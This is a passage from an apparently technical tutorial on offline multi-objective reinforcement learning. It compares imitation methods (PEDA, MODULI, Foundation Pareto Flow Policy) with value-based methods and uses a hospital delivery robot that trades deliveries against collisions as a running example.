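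How much the filter helps depends on the policy. For a simple policy with a squared-error penalty for leaving the data, θ = 0 gave a higher hypervolume than θ = 1 on all ten datasets. On the expert data for one running robot, it raised hypervolume from 2.85 million to 5.76 million. With a diffusion policy, a generative model that can represent several distinct actions in the same state without averaging them, the filter helped on all five expert datasets but made results slightly worse on four of the five amateur ones. An expressive model can apparently keep some of the different behaviors in the data apart by itself, so the filter may remove more useful data than harmful data.

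Cost limits raise a similar problem. On eight DSRL tasks, Liu and colleagues found that a policy imitating every trajectory averaged 3.36 times the cost limit. Imitating only trajectories within the limit reduced the average cost to 0.82 times the limit, but also lowered the normalised reward from 0.64 to 0.52.

### Gaps in coverage

Filtering cannot add behaviour that was never recorded, and even the widest D4MORL datasets leave out much of the range of preference weights that an operator can enter. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits. For the two-objective hopper, the weight on running goes only from 0.32 to 0.56, partly because the robot cannot run without jumping. A request for 0.9 is therefore an *out-of-distribution setting*, meaning that the data contain few or no matching examples.

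Good examples can be scarce even within the range. Only 102 of the 50,000 expert trajectories for the four-legged robot lie on the dataset's Pareto front. This count understates the number of good trajectories, because a slightly luckier run of the same policy is enough to push one off the front. But a method that trains only on the front still has little data and tends to select lucky episodes.

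A policy learns less from data that cover a narrow spread of preferences. On amateur data for the running robot, the better of two imitation methods that Zhu and colleagues tested reached a hypervolume of 5.77 million with the widest spread and 4.86 million with the narrowest. Missing preferences at the ends of the range appear to do more harm than missing preferences in the middle. Yang, Sun and colleagues compared the two cases on expert data, removing 30% of the trajectories each time. One of Zhu and colleagues' methods did worse with the ends missing than with the middle missing on all five two-objective tasks. Yang, Sun and colleagues' own method was nearly unaffected, so in these tasks a network can extend what it has learned beyond the recorded preferences.

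A trade-off between speed and energy is probably easier to extend than one that involves danger, because a little more speed can turn a near miss into a crash. In a small example from 2026, *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* trains a preference-conditioned policy to gather resources while avoiding unsafe regions. At extreme preferences, the policy can become so aggressive that the episode ends early.

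A hospital's records probably contain few examples of very unsafe or very safe driving, since few drivers are reckless and few crawl along all day. Without unsafe examples, the learner may overestimate the value of driving fast, as at the blind corner by the lifts. It also needs very safe examples to learn how few collisions are possible and how many deliveries would be lost by driving that safely.

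A dataset that covers the full range of costs can still lack the most useful episodes. Liu and colleagues removed the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, so that high rewards came mostly with high costs. On one group of tasks, policies trained on these "tempting" data usually earned more reward at a higher cost. Removing the higher-reward half of the high-cost trajectories tended to make policies safer. Smaller datasets also raised costs for most algorithms.

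Data collected under a single preference can still be useful. Lin, Yu and colleagues took existing datasets from policies with one fixed preference and recomputed the rewards for speed and energy. On one dataset, the learned policies reached a hypervolume of 35.6 million, compared with 13.2 million for the recorded trajectories. The method used 30 trial episodes to adjust to each preference, which may be unacceptable where mistakes can hurt people.

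### A checklist before training

- Check that the log separates the objectives and the kinds of harm, and that it distinguishes failures from episodes that ran out of time.
- Plot total reward against total cost for every trajectory, and mark the settings that operators will want. Restrict or collect more data for any setting that falls outside the cloud of points.
- Look at the low-cost part of the plot separately. If all its trajectories earn little reward, the data contain no examples of doing the task both safely and well.
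- Count the serious accidents as well as the total cost. Even 300 shifts without one are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an accident in one shift out of 100.
- Group the episodes by driver or policy, and by conditions such as time of day. Average cost should fall as the safety label rises, including within each set of conditions.
- Recompute the labels without the costliest 1% of trajectories. If they change much, use a less extreme value for C_max.
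- Train a small trial policy and compare its actions at opposite settings in the same recorded states, which requires no new driving. If they hardly differ where the drivers' actions did, try the filter or a more expressive policy.

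## Training by imitation, conditioned on preferences and returns

The simplest way to train a preference-conditioned policy on such records is to have a network predict the recorded action from the state and the preference. This avoids the inflated value estimates that affect other offline methods, but it copies poorly handled shifts as closely as good ones.

*Return conditioning* separates them with another input, the *return-to-go*, which is the return the driver collected from that moment to the end of the episode. The training data might show that drivers who braked at a half-open door tended to finish with few collisions, while those who drove on tended to finish with more deliveries. In use, the robot's software enters a good return as a target, and the network predicts what a driver who achieved it would have done.

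Decision Transformer, a single-objective method from 2021, does this with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its input is the sequence of recent states, actions and returns-to-go. RvS, from the same year, uses a plain network that takes only the current state and the average return-to-go as input. Zhu and colleagues extended both methods to several objectives. They call the resulting family PEDA (Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents) and its members MODT(P) and MORvS(P), where P marks the preference input.

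### PEDA step by step

Objectives come in different units, so PEDA first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. With deliveries listed first, the fast driving style from the first section becomes (1, 0), the moderate one becomes (0.63, 0.71), and the cautious one becomes (0, 1).

PEDA then appends the preference vector to every state, action and return before the network's first layer. This worked best of the four designs Zhu and colleagues tried, although the paper gives no figures for the other three. When they instead gave the transformer a separate preference token at every step, next to the tokens for state, action and return, the predicted actions hardly depended on the preference. This is probably because the transformer also sees the last 20 steps. A driver who was going fast a second ago is probably still going fast, so the preference adds little to the prediction.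 A robot with this fault would carry on as it had started, whatever preference the operator entered.

The return-to-go is also a vector, with one number per objective. PEDA multiplies each number by its preference weight, which made training slightly more stable. The network then predicts the recorded action, and training reduces the squared error.

```
TRAINING
rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset
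fit a linear map f from preference w to return vector g
repeat:
    draw a recorded step: state s, action a, preference w, return-to-go g
    prediction = network(s, w, w * g)
    change the network to reduce |prediction - a|^2

USE, with preference w
g = f(w)
repeat until the episode ends:
    action = network(s, w, w * g)
    carry out the action; observe the reward r and the next state s
    g = g - r
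```

(MORvS(P) uses the average return per remaining step in place of the total, and MODT(P) adds the recent history.)

The software has to request a return for each objective, and PEDA uses the map f to choose it. The map fits a straight line for each objective, which predicts the return that goes with each preference. Requesting the maximum of every objective instead would be out of distribution. For the hospital robot, it would mean requesting 36 deliveries with only one collision. No recorded shift comes close to that, so the data do not determine how the network would respond.

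Suppose the operator enters w = (0.3, 0.7), where the first weight is for deliveries. If each style's preference label is its share of the rescaled returns, a line through the cautious, moderate and fast styles gives a target of (0.35, 0.76), or about 26 deliveries and 2.7 collisions. Multiplying the target by the weights gives (0.11, 0.53). The network receives these two numbers along with the preference and the sensor readings, and might return a speed of 0.4 metres per second for the half-open door. After the next delivery, the target for the rest of the shift falls to about 25 deliveries, while the collision target stays at about 2.7.

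Wherever the front bulges outward, the straight line cuts across the inside of the bulge and sets targets worse than the data show to be possible. At the moderate style's preference, (0.47, 0.53), the line's targets are 28 deliveries and 3.8 collisions, although the moderate style achieves 30 deliveries and 3 collisions.

### What the preference input adds

The table shows the hypervolume that Zhu and colleagues measured on expert data for HalfCheetah, a running robot that trades speed against energy use, and for the three-objective hopper. BC is plain behaviour cloning, without a return input. CQL learns a value function with deliberately low estimates for actions missing from the data.

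| Method | HalfCheetah (millions), with preference | Without | Hopper (×10¹⁰), with preference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORvS | 5.78 | 4.19 | 3.42 | 2.53 |
| MODT | 5.73 | 5.59 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| BC | 5.54 | 1.53 | 2.29 | 0.06 |
| CQL | 5.63 | 3.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Data-generating policies | 5.79 | | 3.73 | |

By HalfCheetah's reward formulas, a robot that stood still for all 500 steps would score 1.25 million, and one that ran at top speed without using energy would score 6.25 million. BC without the preference does little better than standing still. MORvS(P) scores within a fraction of a percent of the policies it imitates on HalfCheetah, but 8% below them on the hopper.

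MODT does well on HalfCheetah even without the preference as an input, because the requested return vector already indicates the trade-off. Replacing that vector with a single weighted sum lowered MODT's score from 5.59 to 4.43 million and MORvS's from 4.19 to 2.89 million. When the models also received the preference, the same change made almost no difference.

MORvS(P) beat the transformer, MODT(P), on all six expert datasets, so MODT(P)'s use of history brought no benefit in these tasks. Adding the preference did not always help. On the noisier amateur data, it slightly lowered MORvS's score for the swimming robot and MODT's score for the three-objective hopper.

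### MODULI: requests that match the preference

A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the actions in its data. If half the drivers passed a trolley on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive straight into it. Generative models avoid this by producing one of the recorded alternatives. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to recorded examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example in small steps.

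MODULI generates a plan, a sequence of states for the robot to pass through, starting from its current state. The preference and the requested return guide each denoising step. To strengthen their influence, the method computes each step with and without them and amplifies the difference. A separate network then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next one in the plan.

MODULI improves on PEDA mainly in how it sets the requested returns. It compares each trajectory only with others whose preferences lie within a small distance ε of its own. For each objective, the worst return in this neighbourhood counts as 0 and the best as 1. The software can then always request 1 for every objective, which means a return as good as the best recorded for similar preferences. Because this method doesn't fit a line, the request can follow a curved front.

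The neighbourhood has to be small because the best values for different objectives may come from different trajectories, and with a wide neighbourhood the policy would again be asked for a combination of returns it can't achieve. It also has to contain enough trajectories to include a good one.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters. On expert data for the two-objective hopper, neighbourhood rescaling gave a hypervolume of 20.7 million, against 14.8 million for the same model conditioned on the maximum of each objective over the whole dataset. For the two-legged walker, the hypervolumes were 5.20 and 2.70 million. They also trained a network to predict the best return for each preference from the trajectories on the dataset's front. This method did about as well as neighbourhood rescaling on expert data and slightly worse on amateur data, where good examples are scarce.

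On five of the six tasks, MODULI trained on complete expert data roughly matched the policies that generated the data. On the three-objective hopper, it scored 3.57 × 10¹⁰, about halfway between MORvS(P) and those policies.

### Sliding towards unseen preferences

When the operator enters a preference outside the data, the diffusion model tends to produce the nearest recorded behaviour. MODULI corrects this with a second network, the *slider*, which learns how the model's noise prediction ε changes as the preference changes:

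slider(x, w) ≈ [ε(x, w + Δ) − ε(x, w − Δ)] / 2Δ,

where x is the partly denoised plan and Δ a small change in preference. For an unseen preference w, the method starts from the nearest recorded one, w₀, and uses

ε(x, w₀) + (w − w₀) · slider(x, w₀)

at every denoising step. If the hospital's records stop at a safety weight of 0.8 and the operator enters 0.9, the correction is 0.1 times the rate of change at 0.8. This is straight-line extrapolation, and it assumes that behaviour keeps changing beyond the data as it did at their edge.

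To test it, Yuan and colleagues removed the trajectories at both ends of the preference range. MODULI then reached a hypervolume of 5.76 million on HalfCheetah and 6.36 million on the four-legged robot, against 5.46 and 6.06 million for MORvS(P). The slider raised the hypervolume in most of the nine tasks where they ran MODULI with and without it. The improvement at the ends was small, and Yuan and colleagues write that the method can "slightly extend" the front. On the two hoppers, MODULI's returns in the missing regions were further from the estimated best than those of MORvS(P). That estimate comes from the return-predicting network, which also has to extrapolate there.

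For a safety setting, falling back on the nearest recorded behaviour is sometimes acceptable. If an operator asks for more speed than any recorded driver used, the fastest recorded driving may be a better response than an extrapolation from it. An operator who asks for more caution than the records contain has more reason to use the slider. Engineers could enable it only for requests for more caution, though nobody has tested this.

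### Foundation Pareto Flow Policy: training in stages

The Foundation Pareto Flow Policy of Yang, Sun and colleagues reuses MODULI's neighbourhood rescaling and, like MODULI, always sets the requested value to 1 for every objective. It generates short sequences of states and actions with rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. During training, the network receives recorded sequences mixed with random noise in varying proportions and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. To generate a sequence, the policy starts from noise and takes ten steps in the predicted direction.

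The researchers also tried an ordinary diffusion model in the same training scheme, and it did about as well. They attribute most of the improvement to the scheme, which has three stages:

1. *Pre-training* uses 70% of the trajectories, good and bad, to teach the general range of behaviour.
2. *Mid-training* continues on the best trajectories only. The researchers take those that no other trajectory dominates, set them aside, and add those that then become undominated. For the four-legged robot's expert data this leaves 264 trajectories out of about 35,000.
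3. *Post-training* adapts the policy to new preferences or a new robot with a small amount of data. A penalty on the squared change in the network's parameters protects what it learned before.

An extra loss term, used in all training stages, keeps the model's predictions for similar preferences distinct. It compares the prediction for each training example with the prediction for the example in the batch that has the nearest preference. The loss rises if the two predictions differ too little relative to the prediction error. Without this term, the pre-trained model's score on the three-objective hopper fell from 3.80 × 10¹⁰ to 3.33 × 10¹⁰, but its scores on the other tasks fell by less than 3%.

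Yang, Sun and colleagues compared the mid-trained policy with MODULI in 36 hypervolume comparisons, on complete data and on data with gaps. The mid-trained policy won 30 and tied three, but its median gain was only 1%. The gain in how evenly the solutions covered the front was much larger, at 29%. Some of the wins depend on the team's own rerun of MODULI. On expert data with missing preferences, the mid-trained policy beat the rerun in 11 of 12 hypervolume comparisons, but it beat Yuan and colleagues' published MODULI figures in 10.

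The way the researchers chose network weights is another reason for caution. At each stage they kept the weights with the best hypervolume, and after pre-training they also considered how well behaviour matched the preference. Measuring hypervolume requires runs in the simulator, so the selection uses information that a fixed dataset does not contain. A hospital could not select weights this way without letting the candidate policies make real decisions.

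#### Text preferences

The policy also accepts instructions in words. D4MORL contains no text, so fixed templates turn each preference vector into a phrase, such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency" for (0.8, 0.2). A separate network learns to predict the phrase's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from a noisy trajectory. When the policy generates a trajectory, this network guides it towards behaviour that fits the phrase.

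Removing the text changed little except on the three-objective hopper, where the score fell from 3.70 × 10¹⁰ to 3.53 × 10¹⁰. Removing the numerical preference lowered the score more, to 3.21 × 10¹⁰, as expected, because the phrases are only coarser versions of the numbers. The experiments do not show how the policy would respond to an instruction that no template contains, such as "slow down near the children's ward".

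#### Few-shot adaptation

Yang, Sun and colleagues also tested the policy on only the missing preferences, before and after 1,000 steps of post-training on good trajectories from those regions. When the gaps were inside the preference range, the policy did well even before post-training, and on all six tasks it beat a network trained from scratch for 1,000 steps.

The results were less even when the ends of the range were missing from the training data. At the missing ends, the walker policy scored 2.46 million before post-training and 3.93 million after, compared with 3.65 million for the network trained from scratch. The effect was similar but smaller on the swimmer. Yet the walker's hypervolume over all settings was 5.22 million whether or not the training data included the ends, so a good overall score can hide poor behaviour at the extreme settings.

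In a harder test, the researchers trained the policy on five robots and then adapted it to the sixth, again with 1,000 steps. The four-legged robot reached 6.13 million, compared with 3.83 million when trained from scratch and 4.25 million for MODULI under the same protocol. The two-objective hopper reached 18.7 million, compared with 13.0 million from scratch. As the paper acknowledges, the policy may have learned something reusable about trade-offs or simply what robot movement looks like, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

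Generating a sequence is also slow. The policy takes 112 milliseconds per action and MODULI takes 126. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 17 to 19 centimetres in that time. PEDA's networks need only one pass per action.

### Discrete actions and a safety objective

Some of the robot's choices are discrete, such as whether to turn left, turn right or wait at a junction. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* adapts the flow approach to such choices. Its policy starts with an action drawn from a model of the recorded behaviour, then jumps between actions at learned rates that depend on the state and the preference. The robot takes the policy's final action.

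Training starts with imitation but does not end there. After the policy has learned to reproduce recorded actions, a second network learns a value Q for each action and objective. The policy then generates 64 candidate actions for each recorded state and trains towards those with a high value under the current preference. In the idealised version of one such update, each action's new probability is

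π(a | s, w) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(β Q_w(s, a)),

where μ is the recorded behaviour, Q_w is the preference-weighted value and β sets how strongly the values count.

Suppose drivers braked at the half-open door 20% of the time, and braking is worth 2 more than driving on under a cautious preference. With β = 1, one update raises the probability of braking to 65%, and a second raises it to 93%. An action that nobody took stays at zero probability however many updates follow. In practice, there are only 64 candidates, their values contain errors, and three to five of them typically carry most of the weight.

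Most of the paper's tests have no safety objective, but one, Resource Gathering, does. In this small grid world, the policy collects gold and diamonds and loses points for hazardous behaviour. The data come from simple hand-written strategies that seek gold, seek diamonds, stay safe or move at random. The method reached 82% of the hypervolume of the dataset's front and found four distinct trade-offs, compared with 67% and one trade-off for a CQL baseline.

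This is weak evidence for a safety setting. To test how behaviour responds to the preference, the researchers varied only the balance between gold and diamonds and held the safety weight fixed. The test shows that an operator can choose what the policy collects, but not that raising the safety weight makes the policy safer.

In another of the paper's experiments, the preference setting worked backwards. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, and the two objectives are to keep the pole up for a long time and to switch actions rarely. As the weight on keeping the pole up rose from 0 to 1, the average episode shortened from 431 to 396 steps. The score for rare switching improved from −318 to −281, although its weight had fallen to zero. Shorter episodes leave less time for switches. An operator would have got better results on either objective by entering the opposite preference, though the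 paper describes the results as smooth movement along the front.

### Can imitation exceed its data?

On amateur data, the imitation methods often beat the policies that generated the data. The table gives hypervolumes for complete amateur datasets and the score of those policies before Zhu and colleagues added noise to the actions. FP2 is the Foundation Pareto Flow Policy after mid-training.

| Task | Noisy policies (the data) | MORvS(P) | MODULI | FP2 | Policies without noise |
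|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (×10⁶) | 5.61 | 6.07 | 6.08 | 6.14 | 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.76 | 5.78 | 5.79 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.11 | 2.79 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.25 |
| Walker (×10⁶) | 4.99 | 4.98 | 5.06 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.09 | 2.77 | 3.33 | 3.60 | 3.73 |

MODULI and FP2 beat the noisy policies on every task, but no method beats the noise-free policies on any task. The type of noise explains much of this. On every robot except the swimmer, the random factor applied to the actions averages exactly 1, so a network that predicts the average action tends to recover the original one. Generative models don't average actions this way, but requesting high returns favours the less disturbed trajectories. Recovering the original policies would produce the same results that Yuan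 and colleagues attribute to their planner joining good parts of different trajectories. Human drivers' errors are unlikely to cancel out so neatly, since if every driver brakes too late, a policy that averages their actions will too.

MORvS(P) also used expert data alongside the amateur data. Zhu and colleagues fitted its map from preferences to returns on expert data only, because a map fitted to poor trajectories sets target returns too low. They add that fitting the map to the best trajectories in a dataset gives similar results.

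A few scores exceed those of the noise-free policies. On complete expert data, FP2 scored 6.40 million on the four-legged robot, where those policies scored 6.32 million. This small margin may arise because a network with a continuous setting can fill the gaps between the 70 or so separate policies. FP2 also scored 21.1 million on the hopper's amateur data after the researchers removed 30% of the trajectories, but only 20.1 million with all of them. Removing data should not help, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

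Return conditioning is poorly suited to larger improvements. Suppose one driver makes 20 deliveries in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, and another makes 10 and then 20. A robot that copied the first driver in the morning and the second in the afternoon would make 40, but every recorded shift totals 30. At the start of the shift, no recorded example matches a request for 40, and a request for 30 matches both drivers equally well.

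Requests for high returns can also favor trajectories that did well by luck. For example, a dataset might contain 100 shifts that differ only at the blind corner by the lifts. In 50 of them, the driver slows down and makes 30 deliveries with no collisions. In the other 50, the driver takes the corner at full speed and makes 31 deliveries, but five of these shifts include a collision. A request for 31 deliveries and no collisions matches only the 45 shifts in which the driver went fast and didn't collide. The network therefore learns to take the corner at full speed, and the robot has a collision in one shift out of ten. Choosing the trajectories on the dataset's front has the same effect, because those 45 shifts dominate all the others.

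D4MORL hardly tests for this problem. Its simulators start every episode within 0.001 of the same position, and the robots meet no trolleys or visitors. In a hospital, averaging the results of all shifts driven in the same way would help, as it does with preference labels. Each fast shift would then be labelled with 31 deliveries and 0.1 collisions, and a request for no collisions would match only shifts in which the driver slowed down.

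## Training with value functions conditioned on preferences

A learner that estimates values can combine one driver's good morning with another's good afternoon, which return conditioning cannot do. If one driver makes 20 deliveries by noon, and another makes 20 in the afternoon after starting from a similar state, the learner can work out that the first driver's morning can lead to 40. This ability, called *stitching*, is the main reason to use value functions, even though they tend to overestimate actions that the data do not cover.

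### One estimate for each objective

These methods train two networks. The *actor* is the policy π(a | s, w). The *critic*, Q(s, a, w), predicts the rest of the return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy under preference w. Like the network that Abels and colleagues built for changing ore prices, it has one output for each objective. For a recorded step and a preference w, the critic's training target is

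y = r + γ Q(s′, a′, w), with a′ drawn from π(· | s′, w).

Here y, r and Q are all vectors, and training reduces the squared distance between y and Q(s, a, w). The preference weights enter only when the actor learns. Its loss is

L_actor = −w · Q(s, a, w), with a drawn from π(· | s, w),

so reducing the loss makes actions with a high weighted return more likely.

The table shows what a critic might predict for the hospital robot at a half-open door. Each pair lists deliveries, then collisions as a negative number.

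| Preference | Drive on | Weighted return | Brake | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (12, −1.5) | 2.55 | (11, −0.8) | 2.74 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (15, −2.5) | 8.00 | (14, −1.8) | 7.68 |

The robot brakes under the first preference and drives on under the second. The predictions for the same action differ between the rows because the robot also drives faster for the rest of the shift under the second preference. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason a critic needs the preference as an input even though its outputs are unweighted.

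The method relies on the weighted sum. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) explain in *AETDICE* that if a nonlinear function is applied to the average return instead, the value of an action depends on the average return of the whole policy, so the learner cannot judge actions one state at a time. One way to avoid this problem is to use a series of weighted sums, as Kubo and colleagues do.

If the function applies to each episode's return, a simpler solution is to add the running totals to the state and reward each step by how much it changes the function's value. Suppose a hospital wants the penalty for a shift to be the square of the number of collisions, so that one shift with ten collisions is worse than two with five each. The first collision then adds 1 to the penalty, the second 3 and the third 5, for a total of 9. An ordinary offline algorithm can learn from these rewards, which favor a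 policy that becomes more careful after each collision.

### Keeping the actor near the data

An actor that only maximises the critic's estimates will find the actions that the critic overestimates. *Policy regularisation* adds a penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour:

L_actor = −w · Q(s, a′, w) + κ L_bc(s, a),

where a′ is the policy's action, a the recorded one, L_bc a behaviour-cloning loss and κ its weight. Lin, Yu and colleagues tried three cloning losses. The simplest is the squared distance between a and a′. The second comes from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each action into a short random code and learns to reconstruct it. The third adds noise to the recorded action and measures how well a diffusion policy predicts that noise.

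The diffusion loss performed best overall, but not on every dataset. On amateur data for the four-legged robot, it gave a hypervolume of 6.15 million, compared with about 5.5 million for the other two losses. On expert data for the two-objective hopper, squared error reached 19.8 million and diffusion only 16.7 million.

The best κ also varies with the preference, because the records cover some kinds of behaviour better than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues therefore treat closeness to the data as one more objective, with a weight b that the policy takes as an input:

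```
TRAINING
repeat:
    draw a recorded step (s, a, r, s')
    draw a preference w close to the trajectory's label
    draw a cloning weight b between 0.2 and 1
    z = ((1 - b) * w, b)
    a1 = action from policy(s', z)
    move Q(s, a, z) towards r + gamma * Q(s', a1, z)
    a2 = action from policy(s, z)
    change the policy to raise
        (1 - b) * w . Q(s, a2, z) - b * eta * cloning_loss(s, a)

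ADJUSTMENT, with preference w
start with a bell curve over b
repeat 3 times:
    draw b from the curve and run 10 episodes
    move the curve towards values of b with a high weighted return
```

The constant eta scales the cloning loss. Dividing the actor's objective by 1 − b gives κ = eta × b / (1 − b), so κ is a quarter of eta at b = 0.2 and equal to eta at b = 0.5. At b = 1, the policy only imitates.

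Abdolmaleki and colleagues had already conditioned a policy on this trade-off in 2021, with task return as the only other objective. They drew the trade-off at random during training and compared the conditioned policy with policies trained separately for each trade-off. The conditioned policy had the higher best score on six of nine simulated control tasks with plain behaviour cloning, and on all nine with a version that favours high-value recorded actions. They suggest conditioning may act as a regulariser.

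#### The price of adjusting at deployment

The adjustment takes 30 live episodes for each preference, or 3,030 for the 101 preferences that Lin, Yu and colleagues evaluated. They describe the risk as limited, because the policy has trained on the whole range of b and only two numbers change. On amateur data, the gain over a fixed weight was small. Hypervolume rose from 18.2 to 18.8 million on the hopper, the largest relative gain of the five tasks, and did not change on HalfCheetah. On the walker, it fell from 4.88 million with the fixed weight to 4.79 million during the adjustment, then rose to 4.97 million afterward.

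For the hospital robot, 30 episodes are 30 shifts among patients. Even if all 30 pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be almost one shift in ten. The search uses only the weighted return to choose b, so when the preference favors deliveries, it may choose a value that causes more collisions.

Engineers also cannot choose the right cloning weight just from how much data each preference has, because the best weight was higher for preferences with more data in some tasks and lower in others. Where mistakes can hurt people, a fixed and fairly high weight is the better choice, and these results suggest that it reduces performance only slightly.

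### When values beat imitation

Value functions should help most when the data contain good decisions but few good episodes. Lin, Yu and colleagues tested this on datasets from policies with a single fixed preference. The table gives hypervolumes in millions for three datasets. Much of the behaviour in them is poor because they record policies at many stages of training. MO-CQL is a preference-conditioned form of CQL, and MORvS(P) is the stronger of the two PEDA imitation methods.

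| Robot | Recorded trajectories | MORvS(P) | MO-CQL | Critic with diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 32.5 |
| Hopper | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| Walker | 10.2 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 14.6 |

The diffusion policy exceeded the front of the recorded trajectories on all nine single-preference datasets, while MORvS(P) did so on five. The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion policy, because MORvS(P) normally trains on the true preference labels but here had only estimates, and it had no live episodes for adjustment. But the adjustment had little effect elsewhere, so it probably does not explain a twofold difference.

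The advantage is much smaller on D4MORL, whose data already cover many preferences with competent behaviour. The diffusion policy beat the team's own run of MORvS(P) on four of five tasks with the amateur datasets, but on only two with the expert datasets. MODULI, a later imitation method that uses no live episodes, has higher reported hypervolumes than the diffusion policy on four of the five amateur datasets. A hospital with skilled drivers of varied styles may therefore gain little from a critic.

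Value functions also handle luck better than requests for high returns. At the blind corner by the lifts, a critic trained on all 100 shifts estimates 0.1 collisions for driving at full speed, because training with squared error makes it predict the average. The robot then slows down once the safety weight exceeds about 0.91. This threshold is high because full speed gains an extra delivery for only 0.1 expected collisions, but the safety weight determines whether the robot slows down, rather than the luck of 45 drivers.

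### Which preference to attach to a recorded step

Because the log records the objectives separately, a learner can reuse any step under any preference. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attach a newly drawn trade-off to the state and the next state each time they use a step, which they call hindsight relabelling. Other methods attach the trade-off that the behaviour achieved, much as a robot's failed attempt to reach a goal still shows how to reach the place where it ended up. However, achieving a trade-off is not evidence that the behaviour was good under that preference.

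Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this practice in online learning, with four algorithms on nine simulated tasks. They first had to fix the usual formula, which sets negative returns to zero before rescaling the returns into weights. With that formula, every shift with a delivery gets the label (1, 0), even one with 25 deliveries and three collisions, and safety never receives any weight.

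Even after the repair, relabelling made results worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. The critic was trained only on the narrow range of trade-offs that the robot achieved. In the 19 harmed combinations, the policy lost more than a tenth of its weighted return on an average of 69% of preferences. On one hopper task, relabelling half of the steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them severely hurt performance. Using a blend of 75% requested and 25% achieved preference restored performance in 16 of the 19.

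The strictest version of Lin, Yu and colleagues' filter for inconsistent demonstrations also trains on each trajectory only under the trade-off it achieved, but it usually improved their results, probably because D4MORL contains a wide range of trade-offs and so the labels stay spread out. They turned the filter off for their single-preference datasets. A hospital whose drivers all behave alike should also turn it off and draw preferences from the whole range that operators will use.

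### Where to combine the objectives

A learner can weight the rewards and train a single-output critic, as Castelletti and colleagues did for their reservoir, or it can estimate each objective's value separately and weight the estimates. The two methods give the same policy if the objectives are combined as a weighted sum and the estimates are perfect. In practice they differ because networks make errors and engineers often rescale the separate signals. *PCHC* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, normalises each objective's estimates before adding them, so that an objective measured in large numbers does not dominate.

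Abdolmaleki and colleagues combined the objectives later still, in the policy. Their algorithm, DiME, first computes a separate improved policy for each objective k,

q_k(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k),

and then trains a single policy to match all of them, with the preference weights setting how much each match counts. The algorithm adjusts each η_k so that every q_k moves a fixed distance from the current policy. Units therefore drop out, and switching from collisions to newtons would no longer change what a setting of 0.3 means.

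However, a policy trained to match several others can end up choosing randomly between extremes. Suppose the robot can drive fast, drive at half speed or stop, with values of 4, 3 and 0 for deliveries and 0, 3 and 4 for safety. Half speed has the best weighted sum under equal weights. Starting from equal probabilities and with η = 1, an update on the weighted sum raises the probability of half speed to 58%, but DiME's update lowers it to 27%. If speed is continuous and the policy is a bell curve, the type of policy the researchers used, the centre of the curve falls between the extremes. This probably helps explain why, in one of their test problems, DiME found compromises that no weighted sum could reach.

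Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *One Policy, Many Styles*. They trained simulated humanoids online, so the results carry over to fixed datasets only by analogy. Each method had three runs of 1.2 billion steps. The reward for walking in a given direction at a given speed had a fixed weight, and the preference divided the remaining weight among five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

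The methods apply the weights at different points. One weights the rewards, and another weights the *advantages*, which estimate how much better each action was than the policy's average. A third weights the policy losses, which it calculates separately for each objective, each with its own limit on the size of the change. In the table, "own response" is the change in an aspect's normalised reward per unit of its own weight, and "side effect" is the average size of the change in the other four.

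| Simulator | Weights applied to | Hypervolume | Own response | Side effect | Task reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 | 7.4% |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 | 8.0% |
| ProtoMotions | Losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 | 7.9% |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 | 0.34% |
| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 | 0.25% |
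| MimicKit | Losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 | 0.32% |

Weighting the rewards gave almost three times the hypervolume and nearly twice the task reward in ProtoMotions, but the lowest hypervolume in MimicKit. A fourth method, which removes the conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients, did about as well in ProtoMotions as weighting the losses. Fall rates are not comparable between the two simulators because they define falls differently.

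Applying the weights later reduced side effects in both simulators, though in ProtoMotions this was partly because the policy hardly responded to changes in the weights. When the researchers weighted the advantages, raising the weight on smoothness improved smoothness in only 53% of comparisons, little better than chance.

A smaller test in a driving simulator had nine objectives, including lane keeping and distance from the road's edge. With weighted rewards, raising an objective's weight changed the other objectives about eight times as much as it changed that objective. With weighted advantages, the two changes were about equal, but the other objectives changed slightly more than they did with weighted rewards. Huang, Chen and colleagues describe this as broadly similar to the humanoid results, which somewhat overstates the similarity.

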